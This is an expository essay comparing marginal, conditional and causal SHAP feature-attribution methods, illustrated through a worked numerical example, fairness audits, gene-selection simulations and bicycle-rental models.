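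The experiment shows that an auditor can't tell from correlation whether a model uses gender. It isn't evidence that QII works, because those zeros follow from the definition. A simulation of discrimination gives better evidence for QII. Datta and colleagues assigned people random ZIP codes, marked a fraction of the codes as discriminatory, and gave a negative result to everyone in the protected group who lived in them. As they raised that fraction, the QII of gender rose almost linearly, so QII tracked a cause whose strength they had set.

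### The question that v(S) answers

In marginal SHAP, v(S) is the average output the model would give if someone overwrote the inputs in S with this instance's values in every record of the reference population and left all other inputs unchanged.

In the running example, anyone with the model and the data can measure v(1) = 20 with a few lines of code that write a 1 into the X1 column of every row and run the model on the file.

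The same number is also the answer to a question that sounds quite different, namely what the model outputs on average if we start from the instance's own record, keep the inputs in S, and replace the rest with values from a random reference record. In the example, we keep X1 = 1 from the instance (1, 1) and redraw X2. Half of the draws give X2 = 0 and an output of 10, and the other half give X2 = 1 and an output of 30, so the average is again 20.

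The two procedures give the same average for every model. If b is a random reference record, setting its features in S to their values from x produces the mixed record (x_S, b_rest). Replacing the other features of x with their values from b produces the same record. The model therefore receives the same inputs with the same frequencies under both procedures.

This equality helps answer a question about which features marginal SHAP intervenes on. A reviewer of Heskes and colleagues' paper, in comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), pointed out that existing versions of SHAP hold features out to simulate how a model behaves without them, and asked why one should think of intervening on the features that are held in. For marginal SHAP, the calculation can be described as intervening on either set. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the inputs in the coalition,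 across a population. Datta and colleagues intervene on the remaining inputs, and for a personal explanation they do so in one person's record. The two descriptions no longer match when setting a feature also changes the features it causes, as in Heskes and colleagues' paper, so the reviewer's question needs a separate answer there.

### What the causal language adds

The do-operator is usually needed when nobody can run the experiment, as in the example of smoking and lighters, and a missed confounder could bias the inference. With a model, the user can run the experiment by setting the inputs to any values and recording the output. No hidden variable can bias the result, because the user sets every input, and the only statistical uncertainty comes from using a sample of reference rows. The user doesn't need the adjustment formula either, because they can directly compute the average it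 estimates.

The derivation is therefore close to a restatement of what the software does. Its main use is to distinguish the conditional expectation from the marginal one, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation of it. Janzing and colleagues were right to insist that if the aim is to measure the effect of the inputs on the output, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] is the wrong quantity, even when it is estimated perfectly.

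The graph also specifies where the intervention takes place, which the do-notation alone does not. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) defines a general family of Shapley values with v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] and notes that v(S) depends on the causal structure of the features. Marginal SHAP is the special case in which the graph separates the real features from the model's inputs. If the graph instead has the real features acting on one another, the same formula can give a different value. The name "interventional SHAP" is accurate for marginal SHAP but also fits other members of the family, so a reader who sees "do" in a paper still has to check whether the intervention sets the real features or the model's inputs.

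However, the do-operator cannot show that people should want this quantity. Janzing and colleagues consider a hypothetical intervention that leaves the remaining inputs unaffected, and conclude that the marginal expectation is the right way to define dropping a feature. This follows if an explanation is meant to measure how the inputs affect the output. Rozenfeld states this premise: "Ultimately, explainability is about causality." The premise suits an auditor who asks whether a system uses gender. Someone who knows only part of an applicant's record and wants the best guess at the model's output has a different aim, and a derivation from the graph cannot show that this aim is mistaken.

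The user also has to choose a reference population, because the argument doesn't determine which one to use. Each choice defines a real experiment on the model, with its own result.

### From a population to one person

People usually use SHAP to explain one case, but most values of v(S) describe a population. In the running example, v(none) = 13 for everybody, and v(1) = 20 for everyone with X1 = 1, including a person with inputs (1, 0), for whom the model returns 10. v(1) uses only that person's X1 and takes the other input from other people's records. In a model with 20 inputs, the value for income alone combines the applicant's income with 19 numbers from each reference record.

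When S contains every input, the whole record comes from the applicant, so there is nothing to average and v(both) = 30 is the model's output for this person. When S contains every input but one, only the remaining input is redrawn. For example, v(2) = 15 is the average output when the applicant's X2 is kept and X1 is redrawn. The output is then 0 half of the time and 30 half of the time, so redrawing X1 lowers this applicant's output by 15 on average. This is a causal statement about the model's output for one record, and Datta and colleagues call the average change the influence of a single input on an individual outcome.

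In one example, a classifier put "Mr. X", a 23-year-old man with capital gains of $14,344, in the low-income group, although only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 belong to it. His Shapley value report listed marital status, relationship and education as the most influential inputs. Mr. X had never married, and he might take the report to mean that the model would have classified him as high-income if his record had said "married". The values for small coalitions are of little help in testing this, because they mix a few of his inputs with many from other people. Keeping the rest of his record and redrawing only his marital status comes closer, but still averages over all the marital statuses in the data. An auditor can test it directly by changing that one entry to "married" and running the model once, without a reference population.

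## Marginal and conditional SHAP compared

Suppose a loan officer knows only an applicant's income and wants to guess the score the bank's model will give. Her best guide is other applicants with the same income, because their debts and savings probably resemble this applicant's. Conditional SHAP uses guesses of this kind. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) points out that E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] is the guess at f(x) with the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows only the features in S. A feature's contribution is the change in this guess when that person learns its value, and its Shapley value averages the change over every order of learning the features.

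In the running example, the model is 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2, the instance is (1, 1), and the two features agree in 80% of cases. Someone who learns only that X1 is 1 expects X2 to be 1 with probability 0.8, so the expected output is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. Someone who learns only that X2 is 1 expects an output of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 13 | 13 |
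| v(1) | 20 | 26 |
| v(2) | 15 | 24 |
| v(both) | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of X1 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Shapley value of X2 | 6 | 7.5 |

Under the conditional definition, X1 adds 13 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, an average of 9.5. X2 adds 11 if first and 4 if second, an average of 7.5.

The two definitions differ most for X2 alone. Writing a 1 into the X2 column of every record raises the average output by 2, whereas learning that X2 is 1 raises the expected output by 11. The other 9 points come from what we can infer about X1 from X2. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* splits every contribution in conditional SHAP into the effect of setting the feature and the effect of what its value lets us infer about the features still unknown. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can join, X1's 9.5 consists of 6.5 from setting and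 3 from inference, while X2's 7.5 consists of 3 from setting and 4.5 from inference. The setting effects differ from the marginal SHAP values of 11 and 6 because they average over the remaining inputs conditional on the features that joined earlier.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature helps predict one that the model uses. Janzing and colleagues show this with the function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 and two binary features that always have the same value, each equal to 1 half of the time. For the instance (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2. Marginal SHAP gives the whole difference of 1/2 to X1. Under conditional SHAP, learning either feature raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing, so X1 and X2 each get 1/4.

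The features need not be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld works out the case of a linear model with two features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

φ_1 = b_1·x_1 + (ρ/2)(b_2·x_1 − b_1·x_2)

This assumes that the expected value of each feature, given the other, is proportional to the other's value, as it is for Gaussian features. If the model doesn't use X1, b_1 is zero, but X1 still gets an attribution of (ρ/2)·b_2·x_1. With a correlation of 0.5 and both features equal to 1, X1 gets a quarter of the credit and X2 gets three quarters.

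Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, which some researchers see as an advantage. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others (2018), who argue that a feature can influence a model indirectly if other inputs carry its information. The classic example is redlining, in which a lender treats people differently by neighbourhood and thereby by race. If the lender's model has no race input, marginal SHAP will give race zero credit. Conditional SHAP can still include race as a feature, and will generally give it credit if it helps predict the inputs that the model uses.

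This credit does not distinguish a proxy from a legitimate criterion that correlates with the protected attribute. The moving company's model uses only lifting ability and approves 20% of women and 60% of men. For a woman who can lift the weights, conditional SHAP gives gender −0.1 and lifting ability 0.7. It would give the same numbers if the company had introduced the lifting test as a pretext for excluding women. The attribution shows that approval is correlated with gender, but so does comparing the two approval rates. Chen and colleagues (2020) recommend conditional SHAP for detecting this kind of bias, and acknowledge that correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

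### Duplicate features

If features can receive credit without affecting the model's output, someone has to decide which features to include. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a feature changes every feature's share of the credit, even if the added feature carries no new information.

Suppose the running example's dataset also contains X3, an exact copy of X2 that the model ignores. X3 adds no information once X2 is known, but it still takes a place in the orders. Under conditional SHAP, X1 contributes 13 when it joins first and 6 otherwise. Adding X3 reduces the fraction of orders in which X1 joins first from 1/2 to 1/3, so X1's share drops from 9.5 to 8.33. X2 and X3 get 4.33 each, so the information they share now gets more credit than X1, 8.67 in total. Marginal SHAP gives X3 zero and leaves the other shares at 11 and 6.

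Kumar and colleagues apply this to a fairness audit of a model in which a permitted feature correlates perfectly with a sensitive one. An auditor who lists both features will report a different share for the sensitive feature than an auditor who lists only the sensitive one, although both are examining the same function.

Conditional SHAP has an advantage over marginal SHAP here. If two models give the same output in every case that can occur, conditional SHAP gives them the same attributions for the same list of features, even if they use the copies differently. Marginal SHAP may give them different attributions, because it also runs the models on cases where the copies have different values.

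### Estimating the conditional distributions

The values 26 and 24 came from a known table of frequencies. In real data, records that match the instance on every feature in S quickly become scarce as S grows. With 1,000 records and ten independent yes/no features that each split the records evenly, about one record will match on all ten. With continuous features, there may be no exact match on even a single feature.

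Aas and colleagues proposed several ways round this. The simplest assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, for which the conditional distribution has a known formula. The absent features then have the expected values

E[X_rest | X_S = x_S] = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ denotes the means, Σ_S,S the covariances among the known features and Σ_rest,S the covariances between the absent features and the known ones. A similar formula gives their spread. The program draws values for the absent features from this distribution, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs. If individual features are far from Gaussian, a Gaussian copula can help. It converts each feature to a Gaussian scale by rank, draws the absent values there and converts them back.

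Another method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It measures the distance D between the instance and each training case on the features in S, and gives the case the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. If σ is small, the estimate relies on a few close cases and is noisy. If σ is large, the estimate also draws on cases that do not resemble the instance. As σ grows, the weights approach equality and the result approaches the marginal value function. In experiments by Aas and colleagues, this method worked well when S had only a few features, but the Gaussian methods did better when S was larger. They therefore also tried a combination that switches to a Gaussian method when S has more than three features.

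Real data have no true attributions to compare such estimates with, so Aas and colleagues simulated data with three or ten features and calculated the exact conditional Shapley values. In the simplest experiment, a linear model with three Gaussian features, the original Kernel SHAP was accurate when the features were independent, but all the other methods outperformed it once the features became more correlated. This confirms that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional SHAP poorly when features are correlated. It cannot show that Kernel SHAP's explanations are wrong, as Aas and colleagues suggest they are, because the experiments treated the conditional values as correct.

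Regression avoids modelling the distributions. Since the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, one can train a second model to predict f(X) from the features in S alone. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with five other classes of method in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They recommend a parametric method, such as the Gaussian one, if its assumptions are nearly correct. Otherwise, they suggest either a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. The regressions took longer to train than the sampling methods but then produced explanations faster.

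*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a copula-based estimator for continuous features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data, and describes the conditional definition as the standard one in the field. Whitehouse and colleagues, writing in the same month, describe the marginal definition as dominant in recent work and note that the most common software uses it.

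### Experiments on linear models

Janzing and colleagues tested the two definitions on linear models, where they considered the correct attribution obvious. In each of 1,000 runs, they simulated 1,000 cases with three Gaussian features and a model that ignored one feature and had random coefficients for the other two. Another version had ten features, three of which the model ignored. They computed conditional SHAP with the Gaussian formula. In both versions, marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attribution, and it was most precise for the ignored features.

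Janzing and colleagues then used real measurements from smartphones that people carried during everyday activities. The dataset has 561 features and about 10,300 cases. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its output for a random case. Marginal SHAP again had smaller errors than conditional SHAP, which they estimated with the distance-weighting method of Aas and colleagues.

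All of these experiments took the "correct" attribution to be b_j(x_j − mean_j), which is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. Marginal SHAP could therefore deviate from it only because the software estimated the means from a sample. The errors of conditional SHAP mostly measure how far the two definitions diverge when features are correlated. The experiments are useful for showing the size of the difference, but they assume that the marginal definition is right, just as the simulations by Aas and colleagues assume that the conditional one is. Janzing and colleagues would reply that anyone can see what each input does from the coefficients of a linear model. That is true, but it justifies the marginal definition only for someone who wants to know what each input does.

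Chen and colleagues looked for practical tasks that would distinguish the two definitions. They began with an illustration using data on 25,535 people from NHANES, a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero credit. When they added BMI to the list of features for conditional SHAP, it received credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and the shares of the other features shrank. This result on real data matches the theoretical examples with ignored and duplicate features. The illustration includes no measure of which definition is better, so it favours neither.

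Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then replaced up to ten features in each order, one at a time, with their average values. They argued that a good explanation should pick out the features whose replacement lowers the predicted risk most. Replacing features in the marginal order lowered it far more than replacing them in the conditional order.

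No other ranking could have beaten marginal SHAP's in Chen and colleagues' test, which measured the change in a logistic regression's log odds as features were replaced with their means. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so replacing feature j with its mean lowers them by b_j(x_j − mean_j), which is the feature's marginal SHAP value on that scale. Replacing features in order of these values, largest first, therefore lowers the log odds as fast as possible.

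Chen and colleagues describe applicants who want to know what they would have to change to receive a loan, but the experiment only overwrote entries in the applicants' records. The result supports using marginal SHAP to identify which entries change the score.

### Finding the genes behind a drug response

In the other main experiment, Chen and colleagues judged SHAP values by a standard that comes from neither definition. They took real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a model to predict the response, ranked the genes by their mean absolute SHAP values, and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top.

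The model was a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. When several genes are correlated, the Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest. Marginal SHAP gives zero to every gene that the model dropped, including any that affect the response. Conditional SHAP gives these dropped genes some of the credit of the genes they correlate with. The conditional SHAP ranking found more of the 40 genes at every list length, and both rankings did better than chance.

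Chen and colleagues then kept marginal SHAP but replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients and so tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Marginal SHAP found more of the 40 genes with the elastic net than with the Lasso, and they report that this combination worked about as well as conditional SHAP with the Lasso. The conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

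This is the fairest of the tests, because the simulation determined the right answer independently of any SHAP definition. But it is a single dataset with a simple response, and the elastic-net result suggests that much of the problem lay in the Lasso's choice of genes. Conditional SHAP can compensate for that choice only where a dropped gene correlates with one the Lasso kept. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect on the response. A laboratory looking for candidates for further experiments may accept these false leads.

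### What analysts did with the explanations

Another way to compare the definitions is to give their explanations to people making decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an April 2026 audit by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five datasets. One dataset held real card payments, and the others covered credit, income and maternal health. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

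The table gives odds ratios with standard errors for three of the eight kinds of explanation. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. "Separate draws" is the variant that draws each absent feature on its own.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
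| Separate draws | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, which, according to the audit, may lead analysts to rely too much on the model. The increase for marginal SHAP was small enough to be due to chance. The audit did not test the two methods against each other, so these results are weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct comparison would be.

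The participants also saw only a rough version of conditional SHAP. The audit approximated the conditional distribution by giving more weight to similar cases, then trained a neural network to produce the attributions quickly. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for conditional SHAP and 80% for marginal SHAP. Some of the difference between the results for conditional and marginal SHAP may therefore come from approximation error, although the audit attributes it to the definitions.

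The participants had to judge whether a payment or a borrower was risky. They could do this well without knowing which inputs the model used, and a correct account of the model might not help them if the model was wrong about the case. The audit is good evidence that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions, but it does not show which definition describes a model better.

### "True to the model or true to the data"

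Chen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the choice depends on what someone wants to learn. They recommend marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, as in the case of the rejected loan applicant. Someone who wants to learn about the process behind the data, like the cancer researcher, may prefer conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data".

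The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP does depend on the question, but "true to the data" is a poor description of conditional SHAP. Both value functions average the model's outputs, and neither uses the real outcomes. If a model returns the same number for everyone, conditional SHAP gives every feature zero, however strongly the features affect the outcome. The data enter conditional SHAP only through the dependence between features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* objects on similar grounds that conditional SHAP is true to both the model and the data. Marginal SHAP describes how the output responds when someone overwrites inputs, and conditional SHAP describes how the expected output changes when someone learns their values.

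Rozenfeld rejects the settlement and argues that nobody should use conditional SHAP with correlated features. In the running example, adding X1 first gives 13 to X1 and 4 to X2, and adding X2 first gives 6 to X1 and 11 to X2. He points out that one would get the first pair by assuming that X1 causes X2, and the second by assuming that X2 causes X1. Conditional SHAP averages the two, so in his view it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. This is a strong objection to reading conditional SHAP values as effects, but it does not apply to reading them as information, because a person can learn X1 and X2 in either order, whichever causes the other.

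Even supporters of conditional SHAP find it hard to keep to that reading. The paper on decomposition considers the function f = X1 in two settings. In a court, X1 records whether a convict has offended before and X2 is race, and race should get no credit because the model does not use it. In a hospital, X1 is a high heart rate, X2 is obesity and the output is the risk of a heart attack. The paper prefers conditional SHAP in the hospital, where it gives obesity part of the credit, arguing that losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk. But conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit if another illness caused both the obesity and the high heart rate, and losing weight changed neither the heart rate nor the prediction.

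## When one feature causes another

Losing weight might lower a patient's heart rate, and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack, but that depends on what is causing the high heart rate. Marginal SHAP ignores this, and conditional SHAP uses only the correlation between weight and heart rate. In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which require a causal graph of the real features as well as the model and the data.

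Heskes and colleagues start from how people explain things. Someone who asks why a model predicts few bicycle rentals on a January day will probably accept "because it is winter", even if the model relies on the temperature and hardly uses the season. Marginal SHAP would give the season almost no credit. Heskes and colleagues object that the method leaves out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, even though people tend to name root causes first.

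### Setting a feature in the world

Causal Shapley values use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the do-operator acts on the real features. Someone sets those in S to the instance's values, whatever they cause changes too, and the model runs on the records that result. The average is still over predictions. (Do-Shapley values replace the prediction with the real outcome.)

Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula, and Heskes and colleagues agree with them up to one step. If the intervention overwrites the model's inputs, the other inputs keep their usual distribution:

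P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_rest)

Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so for them this equation holds only if no feature in S affects a feature outside S. *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning* (Sijben, 2020), a master's thesis by one of Heskes's co-authors, describes the aim as finding "the effect of the real-world features on the models' output". This includes effects that pass through other inputs but excludes correlations due to a common cause.

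Both sides apply the do-operator correctly, but to different interventions. To carry out Heskes and colleagues' intervention, a bank would have to wait until an applicant has had a raise for a year and then collect a new record, in which the applicant's savings and debts may also have changed.

This also answers the reviewer who asked why one should intervene on the features that are held in. Heskes and colleagues start with a random case and set its features one at a time to the instance's values, so each contribution is the effect of a feature having that value. Redrawing the features left out works for marginal SHAP. But when one feature causes another, it would require knowing how this particular person's other features would respond to the change, and a causal graph and population data generally do not determine that.

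### The running example under three graphs

In the running example, X1 and X2 agree in 80% of cases, the model is 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2 and the instance is (1, 1). If X1 causes X2, setting X1 to 1 makes X2 equal to 1 in 80% of cases, so v(1) is 26, as in conditional SHAP. Setting X2 to 1 doesn't change X1, so v(2) is 15, as in marginal SHAP. X1 then adds 13 if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, an average of 14. X2 adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, an average of 3.

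| Causes in the world | v(1) | v(2) | Causal Shapley value of X1 | Causal Shapley value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 26 | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| X2 causes X1 | 20 | 24 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| A hidden common cause | 20 | 15 | 11 | 6 |

All three rows use the same model, data and instance. When the two features share a hidden common cause, setting one does not change the other, so the result equals marginal SHAP.

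The first two rows match the values that path-dependent TreeSHAP gave for the trees that test X1 first and X2 first. In this example, the method lets the feature at the top of the tree determine the distribution of the one below, as a cause would. But the training algorithm orders the tests to improve the fit, so the user gets a causal order that nobody intended.

### Direct and indirect effects

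Heskes and colleagues divide the contribution a feature makes when it joins a coalition into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when the feature takes its new value but the distribution of the features still absent stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the new value.

Suppose X1 causes X2. If X1 joins first, setting it to 1 with X2 unchanged raises the average from 13 to 20, a direct effect of 7. X2 then changes in response, raising the average to 26, an indirect effect of 6. If X1 joins second, X2 is already fixed, so all 15 points are direct. Averaged over the two orders, X1's value of 14 consists of 11 direct points and 3 indirect points. X2 does not cause X1, so its 3 points are all direct.

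Marginal SHAP has no indirect part, and Heskes and colleagues write that it can represent only direct effects. But a feature's marginal value can differ from the direct part of its causal value. Both are 11 for X1, but X2's marginal value is 6 and its direct part is 3. If X2 joins second in the causal calculation, X1 has already made X2 equal to 1 in 80% of cases instead of 50%, so setting it to 1 adds 4 points instead of 10. The shares must still add up to 17, so the 3 points that X1 gains for its indirect effect reduce X2's share by the same amount. A reader therefore can't find a feature's indirect effect by subtracting its marginal SHAP value from its causal one. For X2 this would give −3, although X2 affects no other feature.

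### Letting causes join first

An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) by Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige, keeps the conditional value function but drops the symmetry axiom, averaging only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. Partial causal knowledge is enough for this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a user who knows a single causal ancestor can place it first and weight all orders of the other features equally.

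If X1 causes X2 in the running example, only one order remains, and the asymmetric values are 13 and 4. If X2 causes X1, they are 6 and 11. Rozenfeld averaged these two pairs to get conditional SHAP's 9.5 and 7.5, so his argument that conditional SHAP assumes causation in both directions depends on using asymmetric values. Averaging the causal Shapley values for the two directions gives 10.25 and 6.75, which differ from conditional SHAP's values.

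If the features share a hidden common cause, neither has to come first, so the method uses both orders and returns 9.5 and 7.5. This credits each feature for a correlation that intervening on that feature would not produce. Heskes and colleagues point out that combining the restricted orders with their own value function fixes this, giving asymmetric causal Shapley values.

### Season, temperature and bicycle rentals

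Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model that doesn't use its first feature, f = b·x_2. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of X2 given x_1 is a·x_1. The table shows X1's share of the prediction b·x_2 under four causal graphs that fit the same data. X2 gets the rest.

| Method | Chain: X1 causes X2 | Fork: X2 causes X1 | Hidden common cause | Cycle: each affects the other |
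|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | ½·a·b·x_1 | ½·a·b·x_1 | ½·a·b·x_1 | ½·a·b·x_1 |
| Causal Shapley values | ½·a·b·x_1 | 0 | 0 | ½·a·b·x_1 |
| Asymmetric, conditional | a·b·x_1 | 0 | ½·a·b·x_1 | ½·a·b·x_1 |
| Asymmetric, causal | a·b·x_1 | 0 | 0 | ½·a·b·x_1 |

In the chain, X1 could be the season and X2 the temperature, with f predicting bicycle rentals. In the fork, X1 is the temperature and X2 the season, with f predicting hotel occupancy. In the other two graphs, the features are obesity and sleep apnoea, which may share a genetic cause or make each other worse.

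The chain is the only case where causal Shapley values depend on whether causes must join first. The asymmetric values give temperature b·(x_2 − a·x_1), the effect of how far the day's temperature is from what is expected for the season. Causal Shapley values average this with b·x_2, the effect of how far it is from the all-year average.

Heskes and colleagues also trained a boosted-tree model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. It had seven features: one for the long-term trend, two for the season and four for the weather. They assumed that the trend comes before the season and the season before the weather. They compared two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, when it was 13 °C, and 6,241 for December 3, when it was 13.27 °C. Marginal SHAP explained both days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature.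 Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature.

The example has no correct answer to compare these with. Heskes and colleagues prefer the explanation that seems most natural, citing psychological research that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. They say user studies should test this. Part of their complaint concerns the reference distribution. If it contained only December days, marginal SHAP would count 13 °C as warm, but it would give the season almost no credit, which would not help someone who wants to know how much the season matters.

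Another weakness of asymmetric values is that adding a causal arrow can change them even when the arrow has zero strength and so doesn't affect the data. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is 1 half of the time. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 1/4 by symmetry. If we add a zero-strength arrow from X1 to X2, X1 must join first, which leaves the expected output unchanged. The asymmetric values then become 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, while causal Shapley values stay the same. Heskes and colleagues confirmed the change in asymmetric values with neural networks trained on simulated data.

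### Credit for arrows instead of features

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both solutions. In their example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which determine whether the pavement is wet, and a model predicts slipperiness from the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, although a change of season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values assign all the credit to the season, even though turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, so a feature can lose importance simply because the graph includes other features on the same causal path.

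Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph. Opening an arrow passes on a feature's new value, and the method measures how much the output changes as a result. Suppose that X2 in the running example copies X1 exactly, and we compare (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). X1 has one arrow to the model and another to X2, which has its own arrow to the model. If the arrow from X1 to the model opens first, it adds 10, and the route through X2 then adds 20. If the route through X2 opens first, it adds nothing, and the arrow from X1 to the model then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives 20 to the arrow from X1 to the model and 10 to each arrow on the route through X2.

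The arrows entering the model carry 20 points from X1 and 10 from X2, which are the marginal SHAP values against this baseline. The arrows leaving X1 carry all 30 points, which is what X1 would get if causes had to be added before their effects. Marginal and asymmetric values thus correspond to two cuts through the same graph. The drawback is a longer explanation, with a number for every arrow, and a user who wants a simple ranking of features still has to choose a cut.

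Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, argue that Shapley Flow overlooks variation in a feature that its causes don't explain, such as the part of X2 that X1 doesn't predict. They also criticise asymmetric values for never crediting a cause with what it adds after its effect has joined, such as the 15 points that X1 adds when it joins second in the running example. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on individual arrows to address both problems.

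Their objection to causal Shapley values is less convincing. They consider it incoherent to set an effect to the instance's value without first setting its cause. But the do-operator sets a variable without setting its causes, and such interventions exist. For example, a drug can slow a patient's heart rate without any weight loss.

### Who supplies the graph

All of these methods need causal information that the model and its training data do not contain. Heskes and colleagues ask the user only to give a partial order of groups of features and to state whether the remaining correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from features affecting one another. *shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package that takes the same information.

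A user who puts all the features in a single group still has to make a causal assumption about why they are correlated. Assuming hidden common causes gives marginal SHAP, while assuming mutual influence gives conditional SHAP. Heskes and colleagues' method also requires estimating conditional distributions, for which they assumed Gaussian features.

Experts may know that seasons affect the weather, but most causal links between features are harder to establish. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which proposes another causal version of Shapley values, assumes the causal graph is known and acknowledges that obtaining a valid one often takes expert knowledge. It adds that such graphs suit variables with a fixed meaning, unlike the pixels of an image.

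Data alone may not show which causal graph is right either. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) explains that even perfect tests of conditional independence can narrow the graph down only to a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. In the running example, "X1 causes X2", "X2 causes X1" and a hidden common cause all fit the table of frequencies perfectly, so more records of the same kind would never show whether X1 should get 14, 6.5 or 11.

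One response is to average over the possible graphs. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) works through an example in which two equivalent graphs are equally probable given the data. Weighting the two directions equally in the running example would give 10.25 and 6.75, which are correct under neither graph. Reporting a range is more informative. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, do this when auditing whether a model would treat people differently if they had belonged to another group. They repeat the search for a graph on resampled data and report how much the results vary. But they assume no hidden variables, so a range found this way would leave out the third row of the running example's table.

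### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines causal graph discovery with attribution. It finds the graph with the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links between variables that are independent given others, and then orients as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow. The method then computes each feature's contribution with the do-operator on this graph, multiplies it by the relative size of the feature's estimated effect on the real outcome, and rescales the contributions so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

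In one simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP by definition assigns zero to any feature without a causal path to the outcome, so it gave coffee zero, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. Given the dummy property, Kernel SHAP's result indicates that the model did use coffee, presumably as a sign of smoking and stress. Causal SHAP's zero is therefore wrong as a description of the model, though it correctly reflects coffee's lack of effect on cancer risk.

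Ng and colleagues also measured how close each method came to a "ground truth", and theirs came closest by far. But they computed this ground truth by applying SHAP to a reduced set of features that left out coffee, which again favours a method that ignores coffee.

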